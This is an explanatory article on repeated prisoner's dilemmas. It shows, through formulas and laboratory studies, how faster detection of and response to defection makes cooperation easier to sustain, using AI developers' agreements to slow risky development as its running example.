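# Why faster detection and response to defection promotes cooperation in repeated social dilemmas

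## Repeated social dilemmas and the delays in them

In a social dilemma, each party gains by defecting whatever the others do, yet all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate. To defect is to take the action that benefits oneself at the others' expense. Where the parties have an agreement, this means breaching it. Arms races and overfishing often have this form. Game theorists have long known that parties who deal with each other repeatedly can sometimes sustain cooperation, because each can respond to a defection later. How well this works depends partly on the delay, because a defector profits until the others notice and respond. A shorter delay should therefore reduce the profit from defecting.

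Suppose two AI developers have agreed to hold back a project they both consider risky, such as letting their models design the next generation of models with little human direction. Either could gain a commercial lead by secretly going ahead. If the other finds out and catches up within a week, the defector gains almost nothing, but a two-year lead might be enough to capture the market.

According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI all said in September 2026 that AI development needs to slow down, but competition and profit stood in the way of a joint effort. Three months earlier, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that the company would expect to slow or pause if other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify it. They added that "the incentive to defect quietly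 is enormous", since a developer that kept going might take the lead.

### The dilemma in a single play

The usual model of a social dilemma between two parties is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two accomplices whom the police question separately. Each can get a lighter sentence by confessing, but if both confess, both fare worse than if both had kept silent. For developers A and B, cooperating means holding the project back and defecting means going ahead with it. Each chooses without knowing the other's choice. The table shows each developer's yearly earnings, with A's first.

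| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | −1, 5 |
| A defects | 5, −1 | 0, 0 |

A party that defects against a cooperator gets the temptation payoff of 5 and leaves the other with the sucker's payoff of −1. Mutual cooperation gives each party the cooperation payoff (π) of 3, and mutual defection gives each 0. The defection gain (g) is the extra payoff a party gets by defecting while the other still cooperates, here 5 − 3 = 2 per year. The two developers would do worse by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating, because the average of 5 and −1 is 2.

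If A expects B to hold back, A earns 5 by going ahead and 3 by holding back. If A expects B to go ahead, A earns 0 by going ahead and −1 by holding back. Going ahead, or defecting, is better for A in both cases. B can reason in the same way, so they both defect and earn 0 each, when they could have earned 3 each by holding back. A promise made beforehand does not help if nobody can enforce it, because it doesn't change the payoffs.

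Whether real developers face these payoffs is debatable. A developer that thought the project likely to end in disaster would rate going ahead alone below 3 and would hold back without an agreement. A developer that was sure of winning an open race might prefer the race to mutual restraint and so have no interest in an agreement. The table describes developers between these two positions. The payoffs also depend on how much restraint the agreement requires. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued for slowing progress, not stopping it, and ABC News quotes his reasoning that going "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage and may add a lot of safety. In the table's terms, he is claiming that g is small for a mild speed limit.

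### What repetition changes

Repetition alone is not enough to sustain cooperation. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) explains why a known last round undoes it. In the last round, neither party has a future to protect, so both defect. Both can foresee this, so cooperating in the next-to-last round cannot secure cooperation in the last, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round. A moratorium with a fixed expiry date and no dealings afterwards would have this weakness. The argument fails when the parties do not know which round will be the last, which Axelrod considers the usual case.

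In an open-ended relationship, each party can make its behaviour depend on what the other has done. A strategy is a complete rule for doing so. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each party, in which no party can gain by changing only its own. Repetition can make cooperation an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, but it does not guarantee that the parties will cooperate, because permanent mutual defection is always an equilibrium too.

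The simplest strategy that can achieve this is the trigger strategy, which cooperates until the other party defects and then defects permanently. Tit for tat is milder. It starts by cooperating and then copies the other party's last move. Suppose the developers choose once a year and A defects in the first year. If B plays the trigger strategy, A earns 5 that year and at most 0 in each later year. If B plays tit for tat, A can return to cooperation in the second year, earning −1 while B defects in response, and from the third year both earn 3 again. A then earns a total of 4 over the first two years, compared with 6 under steady cooperation.

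The threat in the trigger strategy is believable, even though the strategy looks extreme. Once both sides expect permanent defection, defecting is the best either can do, so B would have no reason to relent on its own.

How much either threat affects A's choice depends on how much A cares about later years. The discount rate (r) is how fast future payoffs lose weight. A payoff t years away counts for e^(−rt) of the same payoff today, so at r = 0.10 a payoff one year away has a weight of 0.90 and a payoff three years away has a weight of 0.74. A party may discount future payoffs because it is impatient or because the relationship may end before they arrive, and the two reasons have the same effect if it cares only about its expected payoff. Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo (2019) relied on this equivalence in the laboratory experiment in *Frequency of interaction, communication and collusion*.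 Their subjects played a repeated market game without discounting, but after each block of play a random draw could end the game, with the odds set to match r = 0.10.

### Detection, decision, effect

Yearly rounds are a convenience. A developer can start a secret project on any day, and its rival answers when it is able to. What counts is the total delay (L), the time from the start of a defection until the response removes its benefit. It has three parts:

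- The detection delay runs from the start of the defection until the others have evidence of it.
- The decision delay runs from having that evidence to choosing a response.
- The effect delay runs from choosing the response until it costs the defector something.

In the timeline below, A begins the project in secret on 1 January. B needs three months to find out, one month to decide, and two more to rebuild the team and computing capacity for its own version. The last column shows A's gain compared with keeping the agreement, without discounting.

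| Date | Event | A's payoff per year | B's payoff per year | A's accumulated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | A defects; detection delay begins | 5 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 April | B has evidence; decision delay begins | 5 | −1 | 0.50 |
| 1 May | B decides to restart its project; effect delay begins | 5 | −1 | 0.67 |
| 1 July | B's project starts to cost A | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 November | Both projects continue | 0 | 0 | 0 |

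A's gain peaks on 1 July, when the six-month total delay ends. After that, A earns 0 instead of 3, so the gain is gone four months later.

A month of delay adds the same amount to A's profit at whatever stage it occurs. Each month that B saves lowers the peak by about 0.17. Better monitoring that produced evidence by 1 February would bring the response forward to 1 May and limit A's gain to 0.67. B would get the same result by keeping its team and computers ready, so that its decision took effect at once. A plan that let B decide in a day would save only a month, because discovery and rebuilding would still take five. The longest part of the delay therefore usually offers the most room for improvement, though which part is longest varies by case.

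The parts of the delay differ in what it takes to shorten them. Shortening the detection delay takes more or better evidence. B can shorten the decision delay by deciding faster, but it then loses a month in which it could have checked whether the evidence was sound. Preparing before any breach can shorten the effect delay, but idle staff and computers cost money.

How quickly defection must be detected also depends on what the parties have agreed to do. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help improve the next one, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. If such waits bound every developer and inspectors visited monthly, a rival could skip an entire 14-day wait between visits, but not a 60-day one.

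The action period, the length of time for which a party cannot change its current action, is distinct from all three delays. Suppose that B needs no rebuilding time but commits its staff and computers for six months at a time, on 1 January and 1 July. If it learns of the breach in April and decides on a response in May, it still cannot act until July, and the wait for its commitments to run out becomes the effect delay. Even if inspectors discovered the breach on 2 January, B could not respond any sooner. Conversely, a developer that can redirect its staff every morning gains little from that freedom if the evidence takes three months to arrive.

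Many models and experiments do not separate how often parties act from how soon they can detect defection and respond to it. In the market game that Bigoni and colleagues set up, two firms chose how much to produce and had to keep to that quantity for one, two or three periods, depending on the treatment. They learned the resulting prices only at the end of each block. A longer action period therefore delayed both the evidence of defection and the earliest possible response. In any game played in rounds where each party sees the other's move perfectly when the round ends, a defector benefits for exactly one round before the other party can respond, so the total delay equals the action period. This is why much of the research is framed in terms of how often parties interact, even though its subject is how soon they can respond.

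### From frequent moves to quick detection

Axelrod changed his mind about being slow to anger, and came to value a quick response, after seeing the results of his computer tournaments. Game theorists submitted fourteen programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which played one another and a program that chose moves at random. Tit for tat, the simplest entry, won. It won again in a second tournament with sixty-two entries, whose designers knew the results of the first. If a player waits a long time to respond to a defection, the other player learns that defecting is rewarded, and the habit becomes harder to break.

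That finding applies only to decision delays. Every program received its opponent's moves immediately and without error, so the tournaments compared how readily programs retaliated and did not test the effect of slower detection.

Axelrod relied on a separate argument for detection, based on w, the weight of the next move relative to the present one. Suppose the payoffs differ slightly from those of the two developers: 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Against an opponent playing tit for tat, with w = 0.9, steady cooperation earns 30 points, alternating between defection and cooperation 26.3, and constant defection 14. With w = 0.3, steady cooperation comes last with 4.3 points, behind constant defection with 5.4 and alternation with 5.5.

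Because w compares one move with the next, not one year with the next, the parties can raise it by moving more often, without becoming more patient. If a payoff two years away counts for half as much as one today, w is 0.5 for parties who move every two years, about 0.71 for those who move yearly, and about 0.97 for those who move monthly. Axelrod therefore recommended making interactions more frequent and dividing large bargains into small steps. Dividing an arms treaty into many stages gives each side less to gain from cheating at any one stage and more later stages to lose. Henry Kissinger arranged Israel's withdrawal from the Sinai after the 1973 war in stages, each matched to an Egyptian move towards normal relations.

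Axelrod treats quick detection as another way to bring the next move closer. He concluded that an arms control agreement can be stable only if each side can detect violations before they add up to more than the victim's retaliation can offset. Retaliation need not be instant, or even certain, as long as the prospect of it removes the other side's reason to defect. Axelrod does not address the case in which detection improves but long action periods or slow decisions still delay the response.

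A year later Axelrod and the international relations scholar Robert Keohane, in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985), applied the reasoning to states, which have no higher authority to enforce their bargains. They named four things that make the future count for more in present choices: long time horizons, regular stakes, reliable information about what the others are doing, and quick feedback when the others change course. They listed reliable information and quick feedback separately, and a party may have to trade some of one for more of the other.

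The claim to test is that, other things equal, a shorter total delay makes cooperation an equilibrium in more situations and leads real parties to cooperate more. This claim has two main limits. First, when evidence of a defection partly reflects chance, a party that reacts early will sometimes punish a partner who kept the agreement, and enough of these mistakes can destroy the cooperation that the threat was meant to protect. Second, when a defector can win something that nobody can take back, a response can prevent the gain only if it comes before the defector wins it.

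## How a shorter delay removes the gain from defecting

Assume perfect monitoring, so that each developer eventually sees exactly what the other did, though perhaps late. Both developers play the trigger strategy, and a response removes the benefit of a defection L years after the defection starts. Developer A has to decide whether it would earn more by keeping the agreement or by going ahead in secret.

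If A keeps the agreement, it earns π a year indefinitely. A steady payoff that loses weight at rate r adds up to π/r, so with π = 3 and r = 0.1 the agreement is worth 30 to A today. If A defects, it earns π + g a year until the response takes effect and 0 after that. The first L years of a steady payoff make up a share 1 − e^(−rL) of its total value, which puts the value of defecting at (π + g)(1 − e^(−rL))/r. Both values contain 1/r, which cancels, so A has no reason to defect as long as

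(π + g)(1 − e^(−rL)) ≤ π.

Solving for the delay gives

rL ≤ ln(1 + π/g).

For the two developers, with π = 3 and g = 2, the right-hand side is ln 2.5, or about 0.92. Cooperation can therefore survive a delay of up to about 9 years at r = 0.1, 11 months at r = 1 and 2 months at r = 5. If A discounts only because the relationship may end, these rates correspond to relationships that last an average of ten years, one year and ten weeks. A developer that expects one company to win the race within a year or so has an r near 1, however patient it is otherwise. With the six-month delay in the earlier timeline, A would stay in the agreement at the two lower rates but defect at r = 5.

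The discount rate r and the delay L matter only through their product, so halving the delay helps as much as halving the discount rate. Axelrod's advice to make moves more frequent has the same basis, since his discount parameter w equals e^(−rL) when L is the time between moves.

The tolerable delay depends on the payoffs only through the ratio of π to g. Suppose that a mild speed limit, of the sort Amodei favours, cuts the defection gain g from 2 to 0.5 and leaves the cooperation payoff π at 3. The tolerable delay at r = 1 then rises from 11 months to 23. But a mild limit may also bring less safety, and if it cuts π to 0.75, the tolerable delay falls back to 11 months. The harm that B suffers during the delay does not appear in the condition, because it does not affect A's payoff. Each developer has its own payoffs and discount rate, so the delay has to be short enough for whichever is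 most tempted to defect.

Permanent defection is B's harshest possible response, because A can always secure 0 by defecting. No other strategy can sustain steady cooperation at a longer delay, and a milder one needs a shorter delay. If B's response lasted only a year and both then returned to cooperation, the longest delay that sustains cooperation at r = 1 would fall from 11 months to 8.

### When detection is a matter of chance

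A fixed delay is a simplification, because B could learn of the secret project next week or in three years, from a leak, a departing employee or a suspicious power bill. Suppose instead that B detects an ongoing defection at rate ρ, meaning that the chance of detection in any short interval is ρ times its length. The average wait is then 1/ρ. Suppose also, for now, that B's response takes effect as soon as B detects the defection.

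Each further moment of defection earns A an extra g per unit of time and carries a risk ρ per unit of time of losing an agreement worth π/r. Defecting does not pay if g ≤ ρπ/r, or

ρ ≥ rg/π.

Valuing the whole plan gives the same answer. If A discounts at rate r and the payoff from defecting, π + g, may stop at rate ρ, then defecting is worth (π + g)/(r + ρ) in total. This is no more than π/r, the value of cooperating indefinitely, exactly when ρ ≥ rg/π. The table compares the two versions of the condition for the developers' payoffs.

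| Discount rate (r) | Longest fixed delay | Lowest detection rate (ρ) | Longest average delay when detection is random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.2 years | 0.07 a year | 15 years |
| 1 | 11 months | 0.67 a year | 18 months |
| 5 | 2.2 months | 3.3 a year | 3.6 months |

A random delay can be about 60 percent longer on average than a fixed one and still deter A. If r = 1 and B is certain to respond after exactly one year, defecting is worth 3.16 to A, a little more than the 3 it would get from keeping the agreement. If B is instead equally likely to respond at once or after two years, the average delay is still one year, but defecting is worth only 2.16. This is because A loses the first year's profit if B responds at once, and discounting makes that profit worth more than the second year's profit A gains if B responds late.

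The same effect matters for inspections. If inspectors come once a year on a known date, A can start defecting the day after a visit and profit for almost a full year, which at r = 1 is enough to make defection worthwhile. If they came equally often but at unpredictable times, they would detect defection at a rate of 1 a year, above the 0.67 needed to deter it. This assumes that a visit always exposes an ongoing breach and that A cares only about its average result. Unpredictable visits would deter a developer more if it dislikes risk, and less if it is willing to risk everything on a long undetected run.

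B usually needs time to respond after detecting a defection. In the earlier timeline, B took one month to decide and two to rebuild. With those three months added, B has to detect at a rate of at least 1.06 a year at r = 1, which means an average wait of at most about 11 months instead of 18. If deciding and rebuilding together took more than 11 months, no detection system would be good enough, because A would profit for too long even if B found out on the first day.

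### Why cooperation is still not certain

Meeting the condition makes cooperation an equilibrium, but mutual defection remains one too at any positive delay, and experiments suggest that this matters. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data on 2,415 subjects from 15 papers, covering both repeated and one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. They conclude that making cooperation an equilibrium is not enough to get subjects to cooperate at high rates. High rates appear only where cooperating is still a good choice for someone quite unsure of what the other player will do. Subjects also cooperated less in the opening round when the loss from cooperating with a defector was larger. The trigger-strategy condition alone does not easily explain this, because it does not include that loss.

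It does appear in a stricter threshold, which *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo, 2011) derives from axioms about which equilibrium players should select. The same threshold follows from the older concept of risk dominance. One strategy risk-dominates another if it is the better choice for a player who thinks the other player is equally likely to use either.

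Apply this to the trigger strategy and constant defection. Write s for what A loses per year by cooperating alone, here 1. If B turns out to play the trigger strategy as well, A's restraint is worth π/r. If B turns out to be a constant defector, A loses s a year until its own response takes effect, a cost of s(1 − e^(−rL))/r. Constant defection would earn A (π + g)(1 − e^(−rL))/r in the first case and 0 in the second. With even odds, the trigger strategy is at least as good when

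(π + g + s)(1 − e^(−rL)) ≤ π, or rL ≤ ln(1 + π/(g + s)).

For the developers, this limit is ln 2, or about 0.69, compared with 0.92 under the weaker condition. At r = 1, the longest tolerable delay falls from 11 months to about 8. Experimenters usually state the threshold in terms of the discount factor, Axelrod's w, which must be at least 0.5 in this example, compared with 0.4 for cooperation merely to be an equilibrium.

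A shorter delay therefore reduces both what A can gain by exploiting a cooperative partner and what A can lose by trusting an uncooperative one. The next table shows both amounts at r = 1, where lasting cooperation is worth 3. The last column shows how likely A must think B is to play the trigger strategy before A does better by playing it too.

| Total delay | Value of defecting on a cooperator | Cost of cooperating with a defector | Confidence A needs in B |
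|---|---|---|---|
| 11 months | 3.00 | 0.60 | about 100% |
| 9 months | 2.64 | 0.53 | 59% |
| 6 months | 1.97 | 0.39 | 28% |
| 3 months | 1.11 | 0.22 | 10% |
| 1 month | 0.40 | 0.08 | 3% |

With an 11-month delay, A has to be nearly certain that B will cooperate before it tries cooperating. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium with a one-month delay, but a 3 percent chance that B will cooperate is enough for A to try, and A would lose so little from a failed attempt that it could try again later.

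The even odds are a convention, and real players have many strategies beyond these two, but the threshold has still been a good predictor. Blonski and colleagues reported strong predictive power in their own experiment, and Breitmoser (2013), in *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, found a further reason it might work. Above the threshold, there is an equilibrium in which players cooperate after mutual cooperation, defect after mutual defection, and choose at random otherwise. This equilibrium survives small changes in payoffs and small errors in what players see.

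Communication before play may change the threshold. In *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, Andres (2024) derived a different critical discount factor for players who can communicate before choosing their strategies, and found it useful for predicting cooperation in the laboratory. AI developers negotiating an agreement would also be able to communicate first, so the 8-month figure is better read as a rough guide to the effect of doubt than as a precise limit.

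### A known end date

All of this assumes that the relationship has no fixed end. A known end date allows what game theorists call backward induction, the reasoning from the last round that Axelrod described. Suppose the agreement expires after exactly ten years. With a six-month delay, each step of the reasoning rules out cooperation in another six months, so twenty steps rule it out for the full ten years. With a one-day delay, reaching the same conclusion takes about 3,650 steps.

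A shorter delay therefore does not help strictly rational players cooperate when they know the end date. Theorists have found several ways to avoid this result, and these lead to quite different predictions.

One approach is to remove the delay altogether. If time is continuous and players can respond instantly, backward induction cannot start, because there is no last moment before the end. Between any earlier moment and the end there are always more. Stinchcombe (2013), in *Continuous Time Game Theory*, explains that this causes another problem, because there is no next moment either. As a result, a player's rule may not determine what happens. For example, a player who follows the rule "keep doing what you have done so far" could cooperate until noon and defect at every moment after noon. This is consistent with the rule, because there is no first moment after noon at which the player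 breaks it.

Simon and Stinchcombe (1989), in *Extensive Form Games in Continuous Time*, dealt with this by treating continuous time as ordinary rounds on an infinitely fine grid. They allowed only strategies whose outcomes converge as the grid gets finer, which requires, among other things, limiting how often a player can switch. They then discarded weakly dominated strategies, those for which some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better, and repeated the process on what was left. In games like the prisoner's dilemma, the only outcome that survives is full cooperation from beginning to end.

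*Continuous Time Repeated Games* (Bergin and Macleod, 1993) studies the same limit with a different model, in which players cannot reverse an action for a short time after taking it, and that time shrinks to zero. The paper does not discard dominated strategies, and almost any outcome is then possible in the prisoner's dilemma, as long as each player's average payoff is at least the payoff from mutual defection.

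Both results depend on the delay being exactly zero. Calford (2016), in a thesis chapter written with Ryan Oprea, shows this with a game in which two firms choose when to enter a market. The firms do best by waiting together until 40 percent of the game has passed, but each would gain by entering just before the other. With instant responses, any shared entry time up to that point is an equilibrium, but with any lag, the only equilibrium is to enter immediately. If people behaved this way, cutting the delay from a month to a second would have no effect on when they enter, and only eliminating it would.

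The economist Roy Radner had already avoided this break in 1986 by relaxing the assumption that players pursue every gain, however small, rather than by changing how time works. In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than a small amount ε by changing strategy. In a long repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known end, a player who cooperates until the last round, unless the other defects first, always comes close to the best possible average payoff.

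Stinchcombe works out a prisoner's dilemma on an infinitely fine grid that pays 3 each for mutual cooperation and 0 each for mutual defection. If the players pursue every gain, each earns 0. If they ignore gains only slightly larger than one step of the grid, trigger strategies that earn each of them 3 become an approximate equilibrium. Mutual defection is also an approximate equilibrium, as is nearly everything in between. Tolerating very small losses therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't explain why players would choose it. Conlon (1996), in *Cooperation for pennies*, found a similar pattern in a broader class of finitely repeated games, where a very small tolerance (ε) supports full cooperation until very near the end.

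Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2002) objected to Radner's approach in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*. In their example, defecting in the final round earns one extra point. If that round is fifty rounds away and each round counts for 0.9 of the one before, the point is worth only about 0.005 at the start, and a player planning ahead might well overlook it. When the final round arrives, the point is worth its full value. If players judge each gain at the moment they could take it, and ε is below one point, they always defect.

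The objection has force when a long horizon makes the final gain look small, but much less when a fast response actually reduces the gain. Someone who can profit from a last defection for only half a second gains almost nothing, whether they judge the gain at the outset or when they defect. Mailath and colleagues also note that the two ways of judging a gain give the same result when players do not discount future payoffs.

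Doubt about the end date can also make cooperation possible. Abraham Neyman's *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that even a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough. Common knowledge requires each player to know the number, know that the other knows it, and so on without limit. An agreement that the parties might extend would probably not meet that standard.

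### The price of cooperating to the end

Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, carried Radner's idea over to players who respond quickly but not instantly, and obtained a formula that an experiment can test. Their game runs for a fixed time, which they set to 1, and players can switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment. Payoffs accumulate continuously without discounting. Mutual cooperation pays 10 per unit of time, and cooperating with a defector pays 0. The other two payoffs vary:

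- x, between 10 and 20, is the payoff from defecting on a cooperator.
- y, between 0 and 10, is the payoff from mutual defection.
- τ is the reaction time, the total delay as a fraction of the whole game.

A player with a cutoff strategy cooperates until a chosen time and then defects for good. If the other player defects first, the player responds after a lag of τ by defecting for good. If B's cutoff is at time u, A's best reply is to defect at u − τ, so that B's reaction comes at u, when B was going to defect anyway. A could instead plan to cooperate to the end and defect only in reaction to B. The two plans differ only during two short stretches of time.

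| Stretch of time | Payoff rate from the best reply | Payoff rate from cooperating to the end | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last τ before B's cutoff | x | 10 | x − 10 |
| The first τ after B's cutoff | y | 0 | y |

A therefore loses (x + y − 10)τ by cooperating to the end rather than playing the best reply. This loss doesn't depend on when B defects, and it shrinks in proportion as the reaction time gets shorter. If A instead defects too early, at u − z where z is longer than τ, it loses (10 − y)(z − τ) compared with the best reply, and this loss grows the earlier A defects. When A doesn't know B's cutoff, defecting early could lose it much more than the small, fixed amount it risks by waiting.

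The expression x + y − 10 is the defection gain plus the loss from cooperating alone, the same g + s as in the risk-dominance condition. For the two developers it is 2 + 1 = 3 a year. With a six-month delay, A loses at most 1.5 by cooperating to the end of a ten-year agreement, out of the 30 it gets from ten years of cooperation without discounting. A one-month delay reduces this maximum loss to 0.25.

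To predict how much players would cooperate, Friedman and Oprea assumed that both players draw their cutoff times from the same distribution, and that every cutoff in use earns at least as much as cooperating to the end. A player who defects first, instead of waiting for the other to do so, earns x instead of 0 during the reaction time, a gain of xτ, but loses 10 − y per unit of time for as long as the pair would have kept cooperating. The gain and loss are equal at the earliest cutoff in use, so this cutoff comes xτ/(10 − y) before the average one, ignoring a much smaller term. If the distribution is symmetric and runs to the end of the game, the average is halfway between the earliest cutoff and the end, so the earliest cutoff is at 1 − 2xτ/(10 − y).

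Cooperation lasts until the earlier of the two players' cutoffs. If all times in the range are equally likely, the earlier of two draws has its median at 1 − 1/√2, or about 29 percent, of the way through the range. The median pair should then cooperate for a fraction

1 − √2·xτ/(10 − y)

of the game, and a negative value means no cooperation. With x = 18 and y = 4, this gives 96 percent when the reaction time is one hundredth of the game and 47 percent when it is one eighth. The prediction falls in a straight line as reactions slow down, with no jump at zero. Higher values of x and y also lower it, but most theories that allow for some noise or uncertainty share that feature, so the reaction time is the more telling part to test.

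On this scale the developers' payoffs become x = 15 and y = 2.5. For a ten-year agreement the formula gives 98 percent cooperation with a delay of one month, 86 percent with a delay of six months and 43 percent with a delay of two years. These figures only illustrate the size of the effect, since Friedman and Oprea had 60-second games in mind and a real agreement would involve discounting.

Friedman and Oprea acknowledge that their derivation assumes players start out cooperating, use only simple cutoff strategies and all react equally fast. It also assumes that players care little enough about small losses to consider cooperating to the very end, and the loss they must overlook grows with the reaction time. They justify their choice of distributions mainly by its fit with observed behaviour, and the final formula also assumes that cutoffs are uniformly distributed. Other approximate equilibria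 imply different amounts of cooperation. If enough players defected early, for instance, the rest would gain by defecting earlier still, and cooperation could unravel back to the start. Friedman and Oprea worked out the formula after seeing their first laboratory results, so they tested it in new sessions where they controlled reaction times.

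## Laboratory experiments that vary reaction time

Friedman and Oprea had pairs of undergraduates play 60-second games of the prisoner's dilemma. In the continuous version, which followed the rules described in the previous section, each player saw the partner's current choice on a screen. Each player earned 50 cents if both cooperated for the full minute. After every game, the software randomly matched players with new anonymous partners, so nobody could build a reputation.

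Two other versions kept the payoffs and the 60 seconds but limited how often players could respond to each other. The eight-step version divided the minute into steps of 7.5 seconds. Only the choice a player held at the end of a step counted, and the partner saw it only then. In the one-shot version, a single choice settled the payoff for the whole minute.

Subjects in these sessions played 32 games, eight with each of four sets of the payoffs x and y, and their behaviour had settled after the first twelve games. In the remaining games, the median share of time in mutual cooperation was 89 percent in the continuous version, 25 percent in the eight-step version and zero in the one-shot version. The table shows the results for each payoff set and the predictions of Friedman and Oprea's formula.

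| Payoff set | Defecting on a cooperator (x) | Mutual defection (y) | Continuous, observed | Continuous, predicted | Eight steps, observed | Eight steps, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14 | 4 | 93.1% | 96.7% | 75% | 59% |
| Mixed, high x | 18 | 4 | 89.0% | 95.8% | 50% | 47% |
| Mixed, high y | 14 | 8 | 90.5% | 90.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Hard | 18 | 8 | 81.1% | 87.3% | 0% | 0% |

The payoffs mattered much more in the eight-step games, possibly because more money was at stake before a player could respond to a defection. In the hard set, defecting on a cooperator for one 7.5-second step gained a player 5 cents, and cooperating for one step with a partner who kept defecting lost 5 cents. A full minute of mutual cooperation earned only 10 cents more than mutual defection, so one failed attempt to start cooperating cost half the possible benefit. In continuous time, the median player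 responded to a defection within 0.62 seconds, about 1 percent of the game, which reduced both the 5-cent gain and the 5-cent loss to less than half a cent.

It was important that players could try cooperating without losing much, because the computer chose the starting actions at random and three-quarters of games began with at least one player defecting. In the continuous version, 95 percent of those pairs reached mutual cooperation at some point, typically within three seconds.

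Once both players were cooperating, most pairs continued until almost the end. Nearly half the players had no break in mutual cooperation during a game, and another 30 percent had only one, typically with less than three seconds left. When someone defected before the final ten seconds, the defector went back to cooperating first in 82 percent of cases, and the pair eventually resumed mutual cooperation in 85 percent. The players did not need the trigger strategy's permanent punishment to sustain cooperation.

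### From two steps to sixty

The formula came after these results, so the follow-up sessions were a fairer test of it. They used one payoff set, with x = 18 and y = 4, and divided the minute into 2, 4, 8, 15, 30 or 60 steps. Every subject played all six versions several times, in varying order.

The formula predicts no cooperation with 2 or 4 steps, 47 percent with 8, 72 percent with 15, 86 percent with 30 and 93 percent with 60. In the experiment, cooperation did not take hold with 2 or 4 steps. With more steps, it rose almost linearly as the delay shrank, and with one-second steps it came close to the level in continuous time. Friedman and Oprea measured the share of the game that the median pair spent cooperating and when mutual cooperation last occurred. The predictions fell between these two measures and close to both.

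This is good evidence that the length of a step affects cooperation, because the same people behaved differently when only that length changed. But it covers only one set of payoffs, and both players knew when each game would end.

### Fixed and random endings

In *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time*, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2015) varied how games ended, in an experiment separate from the market game described earlier. Their 240 subjects in Bologna could switch actions about six times a second. Mutual cooperation paid 1 token per second and mutual defection 0, while defecting on a cooperator paid 2 and cost the cooperator 2. Some games lasted exactly 20 or 60 seconds. Others could end at any moment but averaged 20 or 60 seconds. The table shows the share of time subjects spent cooperating over all 23 games.

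| Length of game | Known end: mean | Known end: median | Random end: mean | Random end: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 66% | 84% | 67% | 85% |
| 20 seconds | 63% | 79% | 52% | 47% |

A known end reduced cooperation much less than backward induction implies, and the reduction shrank with practice. In the first six of the fixed 60-second games, pairs that had been cooperating stopped for good about 18 seconds before the end, on average. In the last five games, they stopped only 7 seconds before it. In games played in slower rounds, by contrast, players usually learn to defect earlier as they gain experience. Subjects also became quicker to respond to a defection, but Bigoni and colleagues found that this did not explain why cooperation lasted longer.

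The low cooperation rate in the short random games is harder to explain by incentives. With these payoffs and an average length of 20 seconds, the trigger-strategy condition holds for delays of up to about 14 seconds, and the stricter even-odds condition holds for delays of up to nearly 6. Subjects who began by cooperating with a defector took only about 1.6 seconds to stop cooperating, so cooperation should have been easy to sustain.

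Bigoni and colleagues think that players in the short random games were slower to learn that cooperation pays. Some of these games ended within a few seconds, before defectors had lost anything, so those players did well by defecting. In the last five games, an estimated 15 percent of players in the short random games still used strategies that defect from the start, compared with 1 to 7 percent in the other three versions.

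In an additional treatment, game lengths varied in the same way, but subjects knew in advance how long each game would last. Average cooperation rose from 52 to 57 percent, and the share of subjects who cooperated at the start rose from 66 to 78 percent. Bigoni and colleagues conclude that the unpredictable ending reduced cooperation more than the varying lengths did. The averages support this less clearly, since 57 percent is only about halfway from 52 percent to the 63 percent in the fixed 20-second games.

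These results are more encouraging for agreements with an expiry date than the theory for strictly rational players is, provided that the parties can respond within a small fraction of the agreement's term. They also suggest that early experience matters. Parties whose first dealings collapse before a defector has lost anything by defecting may conclude that defection is the better choice, even if the incentives favour cooperation.

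### Removing the human delay

People take about half a second to react, so neither experiment reached the zero delay that the continuous-time theories assume. Calford and Oprea (2017), in *Continuity, Inertia, and Strategic Uncertainty*, achieved zero delay in the market-entry game described earlier. In that game, the two firms do best by entering together at the 40 percent mark, but any reaction delay makes immediate entry the only equilibrium.

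Calford and Oprea froze the game for five seconds when one player entered, so no game time passed during the half-second the other player needed to react. If the other player entered during the freeze, the software treated the two entries as simultaneous. In other versions the clock kept running, and they varied how much the half-second mattered by making the game last 10, 60 or 280 seconds. A further version divided a 60-second game into 4-second steps.

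The next table gives Calford's results for the versions without steps. The entry times are estimates that account for players whose rival entered first, since it was never observed when those players would have entered. The last column shows when entering at once becomes the better choice for a player who thinks the rival is equally likely to enter now or to wait for the 40 percent mark.

| Version | Reaction delay as a share of the game | Median entry time | Entering at once becomes the better bet |
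|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 5% | 2% of the game | from the start |
| 60 seconds | 0.8% | 19% | at 20% |
| 280 seconds | 0.2% | 33% | at 31% |
| Clock stops after an entry | 0 | 39% | at 40% |

In the version with 4-second steps, almost everyone entered at the first opportunity. Strict equilibrium theory predicts this for all three versions with a running clock, but it is wrong about two of them. Players in the 280-second game waited long enough to earn about 95 percent of the maximum joint payoff. Shortening an already short delay therefore still helped, even without eliminating it.

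Players' reaction time was roughly half a second in all the running-clock games, so behaviour changed because of the reaction time's size relative to the length of the game. If the same scaling held for a ten-year agreement, the 0.62-second reaction in Friedman and Oprea's one-minute games would correspond to about five weeks, and one step of their eight-step game to 15 months. These equivalents are rough because a party to a real agreement would also discount later years.

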